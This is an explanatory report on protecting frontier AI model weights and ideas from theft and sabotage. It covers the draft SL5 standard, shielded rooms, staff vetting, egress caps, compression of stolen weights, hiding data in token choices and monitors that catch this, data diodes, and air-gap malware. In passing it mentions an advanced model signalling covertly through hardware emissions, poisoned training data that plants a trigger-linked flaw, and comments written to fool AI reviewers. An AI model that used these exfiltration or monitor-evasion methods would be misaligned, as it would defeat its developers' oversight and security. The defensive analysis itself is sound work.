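This prevents much of the first category on RAND's list, running unauthorised code. However, a signature shows only that the company approved a program. The program may still have flaws, which attackers can sometimes exploit to make it misbehave without adding any code of their own. Running less software leaves fewer programs to exploit and lets reviewers examine each one more carefully.

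Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclaves. AI researchers often work by typing a few lines, looking at the result and changing something. Anyone using an account that allows this could also type a command to copy the weights, and no reviewer would see the command before it ran.

Without interactive sessions, debugging becomes much slower. Suppose a researcher needs 15 one-minute attempts to find a bug. If every attempt first had to go through four hours of testing and signing, finding the same bug would take about 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. Researchers could find many bugs beforehand by running the code on a smaller, less sensitive model in the outer network. But some faults appear only at full scale, such as when thousands of chips work together. To diagnose those, engineers would need tools written and signed in advance.

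People who study how models work internally would probably suffer most. They need direct access to the weights and often don't know what they are looking for until they see it. They too could practise on smaller models, but a finding about a small model may not hold for the one they care about.

Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a weight custodian with the highest level of vetting. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. A spy would then have to recruit two employees instead of one. NIST recommends rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Waiting for a second approval delays work, especially if something breaks at night and the second person is unavailable.

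### Rooms built for secrets

An air gap offers little protection if someone can walk up to a machine and plug in a device. US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in specially built rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical standards set out how to build them, and Thiergart and colleagues apply a subset of these rules to AI companies. They call an area that meets the rules a red zone. Every device with a network path to protected information must be in one, so the rules cover researchers' desks as well as server halls.

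A red zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorised person in. Motion sensors cover the interior. When an alarm goes off, someone must respond within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden.

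These rules address several physical routes on RAND's list, including accessing machines directly and planting small devices like the $180 cable. They also keep an attacker from listening through an employee's hacked phone. Under these rules, researchers have to work in a windowless room and leave their phones outside. They can't work from home or join video calls from their desks.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get "all the frontier engineers to move to the desert", where many data centres are. The standard therefore lets a company build a red zone at an office in a city such as San Francisco and connect it to distant data centres, though the company must then protect the long cables between them.

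One weakness is that the company inspects its own facilities. Thiergart and colleagues would have the company's chief security officer or site security manager approve each one, and they list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Refusing to approve a building might delay the company's next model, so the officer would be under pressure to approve it.

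### Signals that leak through walls

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and causes small fluctuations in its power supply, and a nearby attacker can sometimes recover information from these signals. TEMPEST is the US government's term for this problem and the protections against it. In a red zone, these protections include shielding in the building to block radio signals, special conditioning of the power supply and wired connections for all equipment.

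Racks that process covered models also need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues want this second layer partly because an advanced AI model might be able to communicate secretly by controlling its hardware's emissions.

Leaked signals are a poor way to steal weights directly. An attacker who could read 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to read a one-terabyte file, but only about a quarter of a second to read a 256-bit encryption key. With that key, the attacker could decrypt a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere. A short description of a new training method would leak almost as quickly as the key.

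Specialists disagree about whether such measures are worth the money. In the workshop and interviews for RAND's study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted them, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The standard also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

### Vetting the staff

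Walls and shielding don't stop an employee who works for a foreign state. The standard divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access they give to covered models and critical systems.

| Level | What the employee agrees to | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
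| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limiting outside jobs | Stricter monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also two-person approval and giving notice of travel | Also verified interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Also special custodian rules and restrictions after leaving the company | Also intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. Companies repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

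This should make it harder to place a false applicant in a sensitive job, as Famous Chollima does in ordinary ones. It is less reliable against an employee whom a foreign service recruits later, since he could be bribed the day after he passes a check. A company is also limited to the records that private employers may lawfully use, so it can't search an intelligence agency's files to find out whether an applicant's old friend is a known spy.

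The rules for entering a red zone are stricter still. Only people at SenL-5 may go in unescorted. Someone at SenL-5 must escort everyone else continuously, and the company must log what those visitors do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, which takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays.

Taken literally, this requirement undermines the whole system of levels. Researchers can reach the SL5 network only from red zones, so a company would have to vet them all as custodians or have custodians escort them all day. The June version of the screening rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, refers instead to unescorted access to weight enclaves, which would affect far fewer people. But the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still applies the requirement to all red zones. The Task Force will have to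 resolve this conflict before anyone can estimate how many people need the highest level of vetting.

In the June text, the SL5 Task Force also expresses less confidence in private vetting. The March text presented the five levels as the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, while warning that companies might need the government's help. The task force now says a company can either use the five levels or form a partnership in which the government investigates its staff. It says the partnership would provide the strongest assurance but might require new laws.

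The US government has taken some steps towards such partnerships. Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models, and listed help with vetting as one possibility.

Thiergart said in 2025 that US government security clearances were too slow for AI companies, and that a very high proportion of their technical staff weren't US citizens, some of them perhaps impossible to replace. Excluding them would leave a company without many of the people who build its models. The Information reported, according to Just Security, that US officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but that they left the idea out of an executive order that June because the industry objected.

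The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still asks whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. The March draft also raises two practical difficulties: companies need an equivalent way to screen people from other countries, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may not allow all the monitoring the higher levels call for.

### Two encryptors on every link

When an SL5 network covers several sites, its traffic travels between them over cables that the company can't guard along their whole length. RAND's list of attack routes includes wiretaps, so the company must assume somebody is listening.

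Thiergart and colleagues require at least two hardware encryptors from different manufacturers at each connection between sites. The first encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result. At the other end, matching devices remove the two layers in reverse order. A state with a secret way to break one manufacturer's product would still have to break the other's. The idea comes from the NSA, which calls it the Rule of Two.

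If each product had a one-in-100 chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, and the chances were independent, both would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. Real products are less independent, because two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same software library, and one flaw in it would then open both layers. A company that follows the rule should therefore find out which components each product contains, as well as who makes it.

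The encryptors must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, known as Type 1, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. The authors don't know whether Level 3 is good enough against the strongest attackers.

When traffic from a weight enclave leaves a red zone, it must run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic. A company can install them between neighbouring buildings, but doing so between California and Texas would be impractical.

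Using two encryptors in a row also adds a second device that can break down. For safety, each should stop all traffic if it fails, which would cut researchers off from their data centre. The draft leaves open how to add spares without weakening the protection.

### Training one model at several sites

The rules for weight enclaves may make it impossible to train one model in several data centres. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities must not have a direct network connection. Data that exceeds the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. The March draft set these rules, and the SL5 Task Force kept them in June.

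Training at several sites needs the kind of transfer that the rules forbid. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After processing a batch, each site calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. The sites then combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, which keeps the copies identical, before starting the next batch.

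There is roughly one gradient for every weight, so the gradients take up about as much space as the model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each gradient takes two bytes, and a batch takes ten seconds. Each site would have to send two terabytes every ten seconds, or 1.6 trillion bits a second, for weeks or months.

A limit on outgoing data that keeps a thief from copying a model will also block a set of gradients of the same size. Raising the limit to allow training would also give the thief enough capacity to copy the model. Exempting gradients from the limit wouldn't be safe either, because someone with an early copy of the weights and all the later updates could reconstruct the finished model.

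If the company used drives instead, the sites could combine their work perhaps once a day, which in the example means after every 8,640 batches instead of after every one. Between exchanges, each copy would learn from different data and diverge from the others, and averaging copies that have diverged too far can undo some of what each has learned. Engineers can exchange less data by compressing it or combining results less often, but they would need a very large reduction to make a daily courier practical.

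Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could train a model together through reinforcement learning by exchanging gradients on drives once a day, though they call the idea speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make and score by itself. However, each site would spend the day making attempts with an increasingly outdated version of the model. A spy could also try to steal or swap a drive on the way.

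A company could avoid the problem by training each model in one very large data centre. It could still use its other sites, because separate enclaves can train different models and a courier can carry a finished model from one enclave to another. But the company would need enough electricity and chips at a single site, and a saboteur could stop the training run by disabling that site.

The rules could also change if experts conclude that a long-distance connection can be made secure enough against a state, for example by using several encryptors in a row. Enclaves might then be able to exchange gradients over a network. The SL5 Task Force still listed the question as unresolved in June, so a company planning data centres now has to choose between building everything at one site and betting that connections between sites will be allowed.

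Some specialists would simplify the data centre much further. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses a company most needs to prevent and removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design uses custom machines that run fixed software, have no network connection and need very few people on site. They argue that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside". Their design would give an attacker much less to exploit, but it accepts delays and interruptions. It would suit a company that runs the same training process repeatedly, but not researchers who change their code every day.

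### Why protecting weights doesn't protect ideas

Even a perfect weight enclave wouldn't keep a rival from learning how the company trained its model. Neither the mantrap nor limits on outgoing data can stop a researcher from leaving with an important idea in his head.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. They adapted 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six. Three of the new ones are watching or listening from outside the building, watching or listening from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. Two more are obtaining insights from former employees and skillfully questioning people in conversation so that they reveal more than they intended. The last is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

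Some existing routes, such as eavesdropping, also matter more for stealing ideas than for stealing weights. The experts consulted for the study thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software packages. They were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

Since a company can't put all its ideas on one guarded server, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the ideas into compartments, so each person knows only what they need to know. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights.

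| Level | How the company separates ideas | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal separation | Very little |
| ISL2 | Teams tell only colleagues who need to know | Encrypted devices, security training and exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with code words, access lists and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for research, and software that looks for unusual behaviour |
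| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from administrators | Strict travel rules, reporting of relationships, and remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments, and each compartment has separate suppliers | No remote work on protected ideas, further travel restrictions and living quarters on site |

These levels are in addition to security for the weights, since the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

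Compartments limit how much one spy can take. A spy on the training data team, for example, shouldn't be able to learn how another team has changed the model's architecture. But somebody has to combine all the teams' work in the next training run, and that person will know a lot. The signing rule for weight enclaves protects the weights but exposes the company's best ideas to more people, because reviewers have to examine the training code before they approve it. The company could assign reviewers to compartments, but then no reviewer would see how the parts work together, and they might miss a flaw there.

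AI tools can also weaken the divisions. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code may reveal one team's secrets when answering another team's question. To prevent this, the company would have to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. At ISL4, the company also has to stop using coding assistants that run outside its own systems.

RAND's experts agreed that compartments are essential for protecting ideas, but disagreed sharply about strict measures that would hurt productivity and company culture. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and the harm would be large, but they differed over whether protecting the ideas was worth it. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the group had little first-hand knowledge of how much separation researchers could work with. Thiergart, who leads the effort to make SL5 practical,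 has said that the extreme compartments typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

How strictly a company should protect an idea depends partly on how long the idea stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give a company an advantage for only weeks, and others may for years. A company would gain little by restricting researchers' travel to protect something its rivals will soon discover. It could save the strictest compartments for a few ideas with lasting value, but it would have to recognise them before researchers had discussed them in meetings and shared them widely.

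## Limiting how fast data can leave

Even an isolated weight enclave has to send out the model's answers, and an intruder could use the same connection to send out the weights. But the weights are far larger than the text a model has to produce. If hardware at the enclave's boundary caps egress (data leaving the network), copying the weights could take years, even if nobody notices the theft. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early account of the idea, Ryan Greenblatt argues that such a cap might work even if attackers had completely taken over the servers that run the model. A cap would do much less to protect source code or a dissident's emails, because those files are small.

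### Size divided by rate

The time a theft takes follows from a simple formula:

time = size of the file ÷ rate available to the thief

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief who could send one megabyte a second would need 11.6 days to copy it. At 10 kilobytes a second, he would need about 3.2 years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

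A cautious designer would assume that the thief gets the whole rate, though he may get less because researchers would notice if he crowded out the model's answers. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic through all of the enclave's exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 10 kilobytes a second, together they could send the terabyte in under three hours.

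In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require the limit to be enforced in hardware, since an intruder who controlled the enclave's computers might be able to change a software setting. They let each company set the rate, which it should base on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They also say a company needs other controls if its model isn't much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

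### How small a thief can make the file

A thief doesn't need an exact copy of a model's weights. AI companies often store weights less precisely to save money, using 8 or 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further a thief could compress them. Unlike a company, which needs the compressed model to run quickly as it is, a thief can spend time and computing power repairing it afterwards.

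Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. The thief would send only the list and the codes that refer to it, rebuild approximate weights at the other end, and train the model a little more to recover its abilities.

The best result came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained. The original model scored 56.5%. The retraining used about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the abilities came from the compressed weights.

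Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The one-terabyte file in the example uses only 8 bits per parameter, so the same method would shrink it about sevenfold.

| Bits per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 10 kilobytes a second | Evidence that the model would still work |
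|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years | Common practice |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 1.6 years | Common practice |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 1.7 days | 5.5 months | Small loss in a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 3.5 hours | 14.5 days | Rebuilt weights close to the originals, but no test scores |

The lower rows are much less certain. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test at about 1.5 bits, losing roughly half its advantage over guessing. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or need more retraining. The figure of 0.1 bits comes from a 70-billion-parameter model whose rebuilt weights were numerically close to the originals. The team didn't test whether that model could still answer questions, and nobody has published such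 a test on a frontier model.

A company choosing a cap should still plan for a thief who compresses the file. The hackers who used BRICKSTORM stayed in one network for about 17 months. In that time, a thief limited to 10 kilobytes a second could send less than half of the one-terabyte file, but could send the 144-gigabyte compressed version three times. To make the compressed file take two years to send, the company would have to lower the cap to about 2.3 kilobytes a second.

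Training models to resist compression hasn't helped much so far. When Brown and colleagues tried it on a small model, the model became only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the company stored that copy. It could help investigators trace a stolen model, though it wouldn't prevent the theft. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is less than a hundredth of what a thief would use to repair the model. The team also didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

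### Why public services need a higher cap

If a company's customers receive a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the cap must allow at least four megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that would have the one-terabyte file in 2.9 days. In a discussion of Greenblatt's post on LessWrong, one commenter says that a leading model's normal commercial output is plausibly similar in size to its weights. A cap high enough for such a service therefore gives defenders little time.

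A thief who wants to stay hidden has to work more slowly. Brown and colleagues imagine one who has compromised the company's servers and controls 200,000 customer accounts. He hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive, using a tenth of the data to carry them. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing a GPT-4-sized model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take 6,000 days, or 188 days if the model were compressed 32-fold. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days uncompressed and less than four days compressed.

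They assume that the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. If only text could leave the servers, the thief would have an 83% chance of stealing the whole compressed model undetected, compared with 0.25% for the full-sized one. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, his chance with the compressed model would fall to about 15%. A tight cap is therefore more useful alongside good detection, because it gives the defenders more days to catch him. The company can also generate images and audio on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the servers holding the language model's weights.

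Internal research needs much less bandwidth. Ten kilobytes a second is about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for roughly 450 people reading continuously. AI agents that run experiments could produce far more text than people can read, but most of it doesn't have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or combining many results into one. A powerful model could also send out only a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

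*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes something similar for customers. Ordinary language compresses better than weights do, so a company that compressed its answers could set a lower cap. For its most capable model, it could also put a weaker "gateway" model outside the enclave to write the full answers. The gateway would send questions to the stronger model, and only a few bits of reply would leave the enclave. Suppose the million tokens a second in the example were 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. If each answer needed only ten bits from the stronger model, the cap could be 2.5 kilobytes a second, and stealing a terabyte would take more than 12 years. But ten bits can convey only limited help, so customers might get worse answers, and the gateway's own weights would have less protection.

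### Checking that answers really come from the model

A company that can't lower its cap can try to stop thieves from using the permitted traffic to carry stolen data. Thieves could hide the data inside ordinary-looking messages, a technique called steganography. A language model often has several plausible choices for its next token, so an intruder who controls the server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The customer would receive a normal answer, and the intruder's accomplice could read the bits hidden in it.

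Rinberg and colleagues detect this by repeating the model's work. A model normally calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one using a random number, which is generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same prompt, model and seed should pick the same tokens. The company therefore records the seeds, and a trusted server checks a random sample of answers. Checking an answer costs less than writing it, because the server can examine all the tokens in one pass.

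Even computers that haven't been tampered with sometimes produce different outputs from the same input. Graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences, and these can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The checking server must therefore accept some mismatches, and an intruder can hide data in them. Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that their checker would accept at each position in an answer. An intruder can send one bit at a position where two tokens are acceptable, but nothing where only one is.

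The tests covered models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters and used 500 prompts from real chats. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the checks left a thief less than 0.5% of the answers' data capacity. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the model to 1.15 bits per parameter would cut that to about 29 days.

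This result depends on the checking server and the logs being secure, and on the intruder not knowing which answers the company will check. The false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper's abstract puts it at less than 1 in 100 and the body at 1 in 10,000. If these are rates per token, checking every token in the example would produce up to 10,000 false alarms a second at the first rate and 100 at the second.

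In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) turned the earlier method into a simple alarm that went off at the first token the method classed as dangerous. On all four models they tested, it gave a false alarm in at least 98% of simulated streams of 250 harmless answers. It also missed every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, because the intruder used only likely tokens, which the method classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

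Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers. It first measures how often harmless answers contain mismatches that a near-tie can't easily explain. It then keeps a running score that rises if these mismatches become more common, and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. They designed it to have at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. That guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used for the first measurements, so a public service would often have to measure again.

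The new monitor detected every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seeds can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, which is much harder to detect. The monitor always detected this kind of intruder on one 32-billion-parameter model when he sent 0.026 bits per token, but never did so within 250 answers on a 30-billion-parameter model, even at 0.030 bits per token.

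At the second of those rates, an attacker could send 3.8 kilobytes of hidden data per second through a million tokens per second of output. Stealing the one-terabyte file would take about eight years, and the 144-gigabyte version would take 14 months. This assumes that he controls all the traffic and that the monitor continues to miss him beyond the 250 answers tested. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

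### What Anthropic and OpenAI use

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. This approach relies more on detection than the SL5 cap does. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until an intruder would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It also said that to introduce the controls, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, and that this helped it detect and respond to attacks.

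In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its longer report on these measures, Anthropic says that they protect the weights against non-state attackers, so it wasn't claiming that they could stop a foreign intelligence service. The announcement doesn't give the limit either, so outsiders can't use the formula to calculate how long a theft would take. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both studies on checking a model's answers, but this doesn't show that the company uses either method on Claude.

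OpenAI reportedly blocks outbound connections by default, so its systems can connect only to approved destinations. This would stop ordinary malware from contacting an unknown server. But it doesn't limit how much data can leave, so it wouldn't stop an intruder from hiding weights in answers to customers.

### What a cap doesn't stop

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out. A one-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive. The limit also doesn't protect the encrypted drives that couriers carry between SL5 sites.

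Small secrets can get out almost immediately. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 60-kilobyte document describing a new training method would take six seconds to send. RAND notes that a model's architecture is also small enough to send over a network. The model's ordinary answers are useful for distillation. An intruder who copied all the text leaving at 10 kilobytes a second would collect 6.4 billion tokens in about 30 days, as many as in one part of the training data for DeepSeek's R1.

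Some models are small enough to steal despite the cap. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take just over nine days to copy out at 10 kilobytes a second, and less than a day and a half if compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. The company would need a much lower limit for such a small model, and that could make the model too slow to use.

A cap on outgoing data also does little against sabotage. An intruder has to get instructions in to poison the training data, alter the weights or delete the only copy, but doesn't need to send anything out.

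## Moving data across an air gap, and how attackers have done it

To sabotage a model on an air-gapped network, an attacker has to get something into the network, and the company brings things in all the time. Researchers need new training data and software, engineers need security patches, and technicians have to replace broken chips and disks. Results and logs also have to come out. An attacker can try to use any of these transfers, so the network's security depends heavily on how the company handles them.

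### Carrying drives

The simplest method is to copy files to a removable drive and carry it across. This can be fast. Someone who copies and delivers ten full 20-terabyte drives in four hours moves an average of about 110 billion bits a second.

Because there is no live connection, an outside attacker can't type a command and see the result right away. They have to wait until somebody next carries a drive across, which may take days. The company can also log each drive and scan it on a separate machine before it crosses.

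A drive that brings an update in can take secrets out on its way back. A company can prevent this by using write-once discs or by never letting an imported drive leave. A broken disk may still hold readable data, so the company should destroy it on site rather than send it out for repair.

Scanning is also unreliable against a state, which can write malware that no scanner has seen. Encrypting the drive protects the files if a courier loses it, but if the computer that wrote the files was infected, the drive will carry the malware too. The drive itself may be dangerous too, since it contains a small processor that an attacker can reprogram to imitate a keyboard and type commands.

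### Data diodes

A data diode is a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. It typically has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side, joined by an optical fibre. The receiving side has no light source, so no software can make it send anything back.

The protection a diode gives depends on which way it points. If it points inwards, the company can import data and nothing can leave through the diode, but malware can still come in and do damage. If it points outwards, the company can send its security logs to analysts elsewhere, and nobody can use that link to attack the isolated network. But an intruder who is already inside could send out secrets along with the logs.

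One-way links also make ordinary file transfers harder. Normally the receiving computer confirms each piece of a file, and the sender repeats any that went missing. A diode blocks those confirmations, so the sender can't tell what to repeat. If a terabyte file travels in about 700 million packets and one in a million is lost, the file will arrive with about 700 packets missing. If the sender transmitted everything twice, and losses were independent, the chance that even one packet would lose both copies would fall below one in a thousand. The receiver can check the file's fingerprint, but if it doesn't match, a person has to ask for the file again.

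A weight enclave that receives questions and returns answers needs data to flow both ways, so a single diode isn't enough. The company could install two diodes pointing in opposite directions and put different checks on each path. But together they form a two-way connection, so an attacker could send instructions through one and receive stolen data through the other.

### Cross-domain solutions

A diode doesn't examine the data that passes through it, so governments use cross-domain solutions, which are guarded gateways between networks of different sensitivity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) advises blocking everything except data that fits predefined rules. A gateway may contain a diode, antivirus software and a machine for opening suspicious files to see what they do.

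Suppose a researcher wants to import a scientific paper. The gateway receives the file and ends the outside connection, so the sender's computer never communicates directly with one inside. It checks that the file is the type it appears to be and that every part follows the rules of that format. It can then rebuild the document by copying the text and pictures into a new file. This leaves behind any script in the original, even one that no antivirus program would have recognised.

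*Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check a file's structure in hardware, which is harder for malware to tamper with than software. These checks catch files disguised as another type and data hidden between valid fields. They also protect programs on the receiving side that don't check their own input properly.

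Careful checking takes time. The team's parser for JSON, a common text format, can handle 24 million bits a second. The maker of a commercial one-way device claims 10 billion, but Cliche and colleagues think that figure comes from laboratory conditions and probably doesn't include checking the content. A 60-terabyte training set would take about 13 hours at the faster rate, but 231 days through one parser. A company could cut that to under two and a half days by running 100 parsers in parallel, but it would need a parser for every format it wanted to import.

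Rebuilding works for documents, whose readers need only the text and pictures, but not for software, which has to contain instructions. A gateway can confirm who signed a program and scan it for known malware, but neither check would catch a flaw inserted at the supplier.

Gateways also can't reliably stop an insider or malware from hiding stolen data in files that are allowed to leave. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says there are effectively unlimited ways to do this, so a gateway that handles complex files can only reduce how much gets out. Model weights would be particularly hard to check, because someone could hide data in the least important digits of a few billion numbers without obviously affecting the model.

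An attacker might target the gateway itself by breaking its filters or tampering with the system that decides who may use it. The gateway should therefore block all traffic if a component fails, and no single failure should expose the protected network.

Buyers have had little independent evidence about how well these products resist attack. *vCDS*, a 2021 paper by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, reported that US defence agencies were the sole operators of most of them, and that outsiders couldn't obtain the specifications or test results. It also found that existing products lacked formal proofs, which show mathematically that the core software does what its designers intended. The researchers were proposing a rival design based on seL4, a small operating-system core with such proofs, so they had a reason to stress this weakness. A proof covers only the properties someone has written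 down, and it wouldn't help if an administrator gave the gateway the wrong rules.

### Screening for poisoned data

The draft SL5 standard uses a staging area for all imports. Thiergart and colleagues require the machines there to be physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen the incoming data, including text, code, images, audio and video. Anything the tools flag or can't process goes into quarantine, where a person decides whether to admit it. Companies should set stricter thresholds for training data and for code that runs their infrastructure.

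If the company enforces this properly, nothing can enter without screening. But the detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, and let companies check just a sample if there is too much, so a file that the tools wrongly accept can enter without anyone reading it.

This is a serious weakness for AI developers, because data can harm a model without containing malware. An attacker could publish thousands of pages of programming advice in which a rare phrase always appears beside code with the same subtle flaw. A model trained on those pages might learn to write the flaw whenever it sees the phrase. The pages are ordinary text in a valid format, so a structure check would accept them. Rebuilding the files wouldn't help either, because it would preserve the harmful text.

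Other harmful content takes effect when a trained model reads it. A comment in an imported program might persuade an AI model to approve it despite a security hole. Companies will want to use language models for screening because people can't read everything, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can design inputs to fool AI reviewers too.

The amount of data makes human review difficult. Suppose a company imports 100 million documents, of which 500 are poisoned, and its tools catch 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. The tools would miss 50 poisoned documents and quarantine the other 450, along with about a million harmless ones. Reading everything in quarantine would take nearly 17,000 hours at a minute per document. If reviewers read one in a hundred, they would see only four or five of the poisoned documents, and might not recognise them.

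Delaying imports probably helps less with training data than with software packages, because text that affects a model only after training might look normal for years.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem. They call the best available measures "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and want companies to fund research into better ones. A company can reduce its exposure by importing less data and recording where each document came from, so that it can remove a bad source and retrain. But retraining a frontier model is expensive, and the company would first have to discover that the source was bad.

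### How malware has crossed on USB drives

The best survey of real attacks is by the security company ESET (2021), which compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross air gaps. All used USB drives, ran on Windows and collected information for spies. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, which could start a program when someone plugged in a drive.

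Most of the 17 pieces of malware worked through a computer with internet access. The attackers infected that computer, often by email, and waited for someone to plug in a drive that was also used on the isolated network. The malware copied itself to the drive and then to the isolated machine. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, which suggests the attackers had someone on site. About half could only send information out, so their operators had to decide in advance what the malware should look for.

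One of the best-known cases is Agent.BTZ, which got into US military networks, including classified ones, in 2008. The US Department of Defense later said that the breach began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), the malware wrote a file containing details of the infected machine and logs of the malware's activity to every USB drive connected to that machine. This gave it a way to get information out, but doesn't establish that secret documents reached its operators. Some researchers attribute it to Turla, a group linked to Russia, but ESET notes that others are unconvinced.

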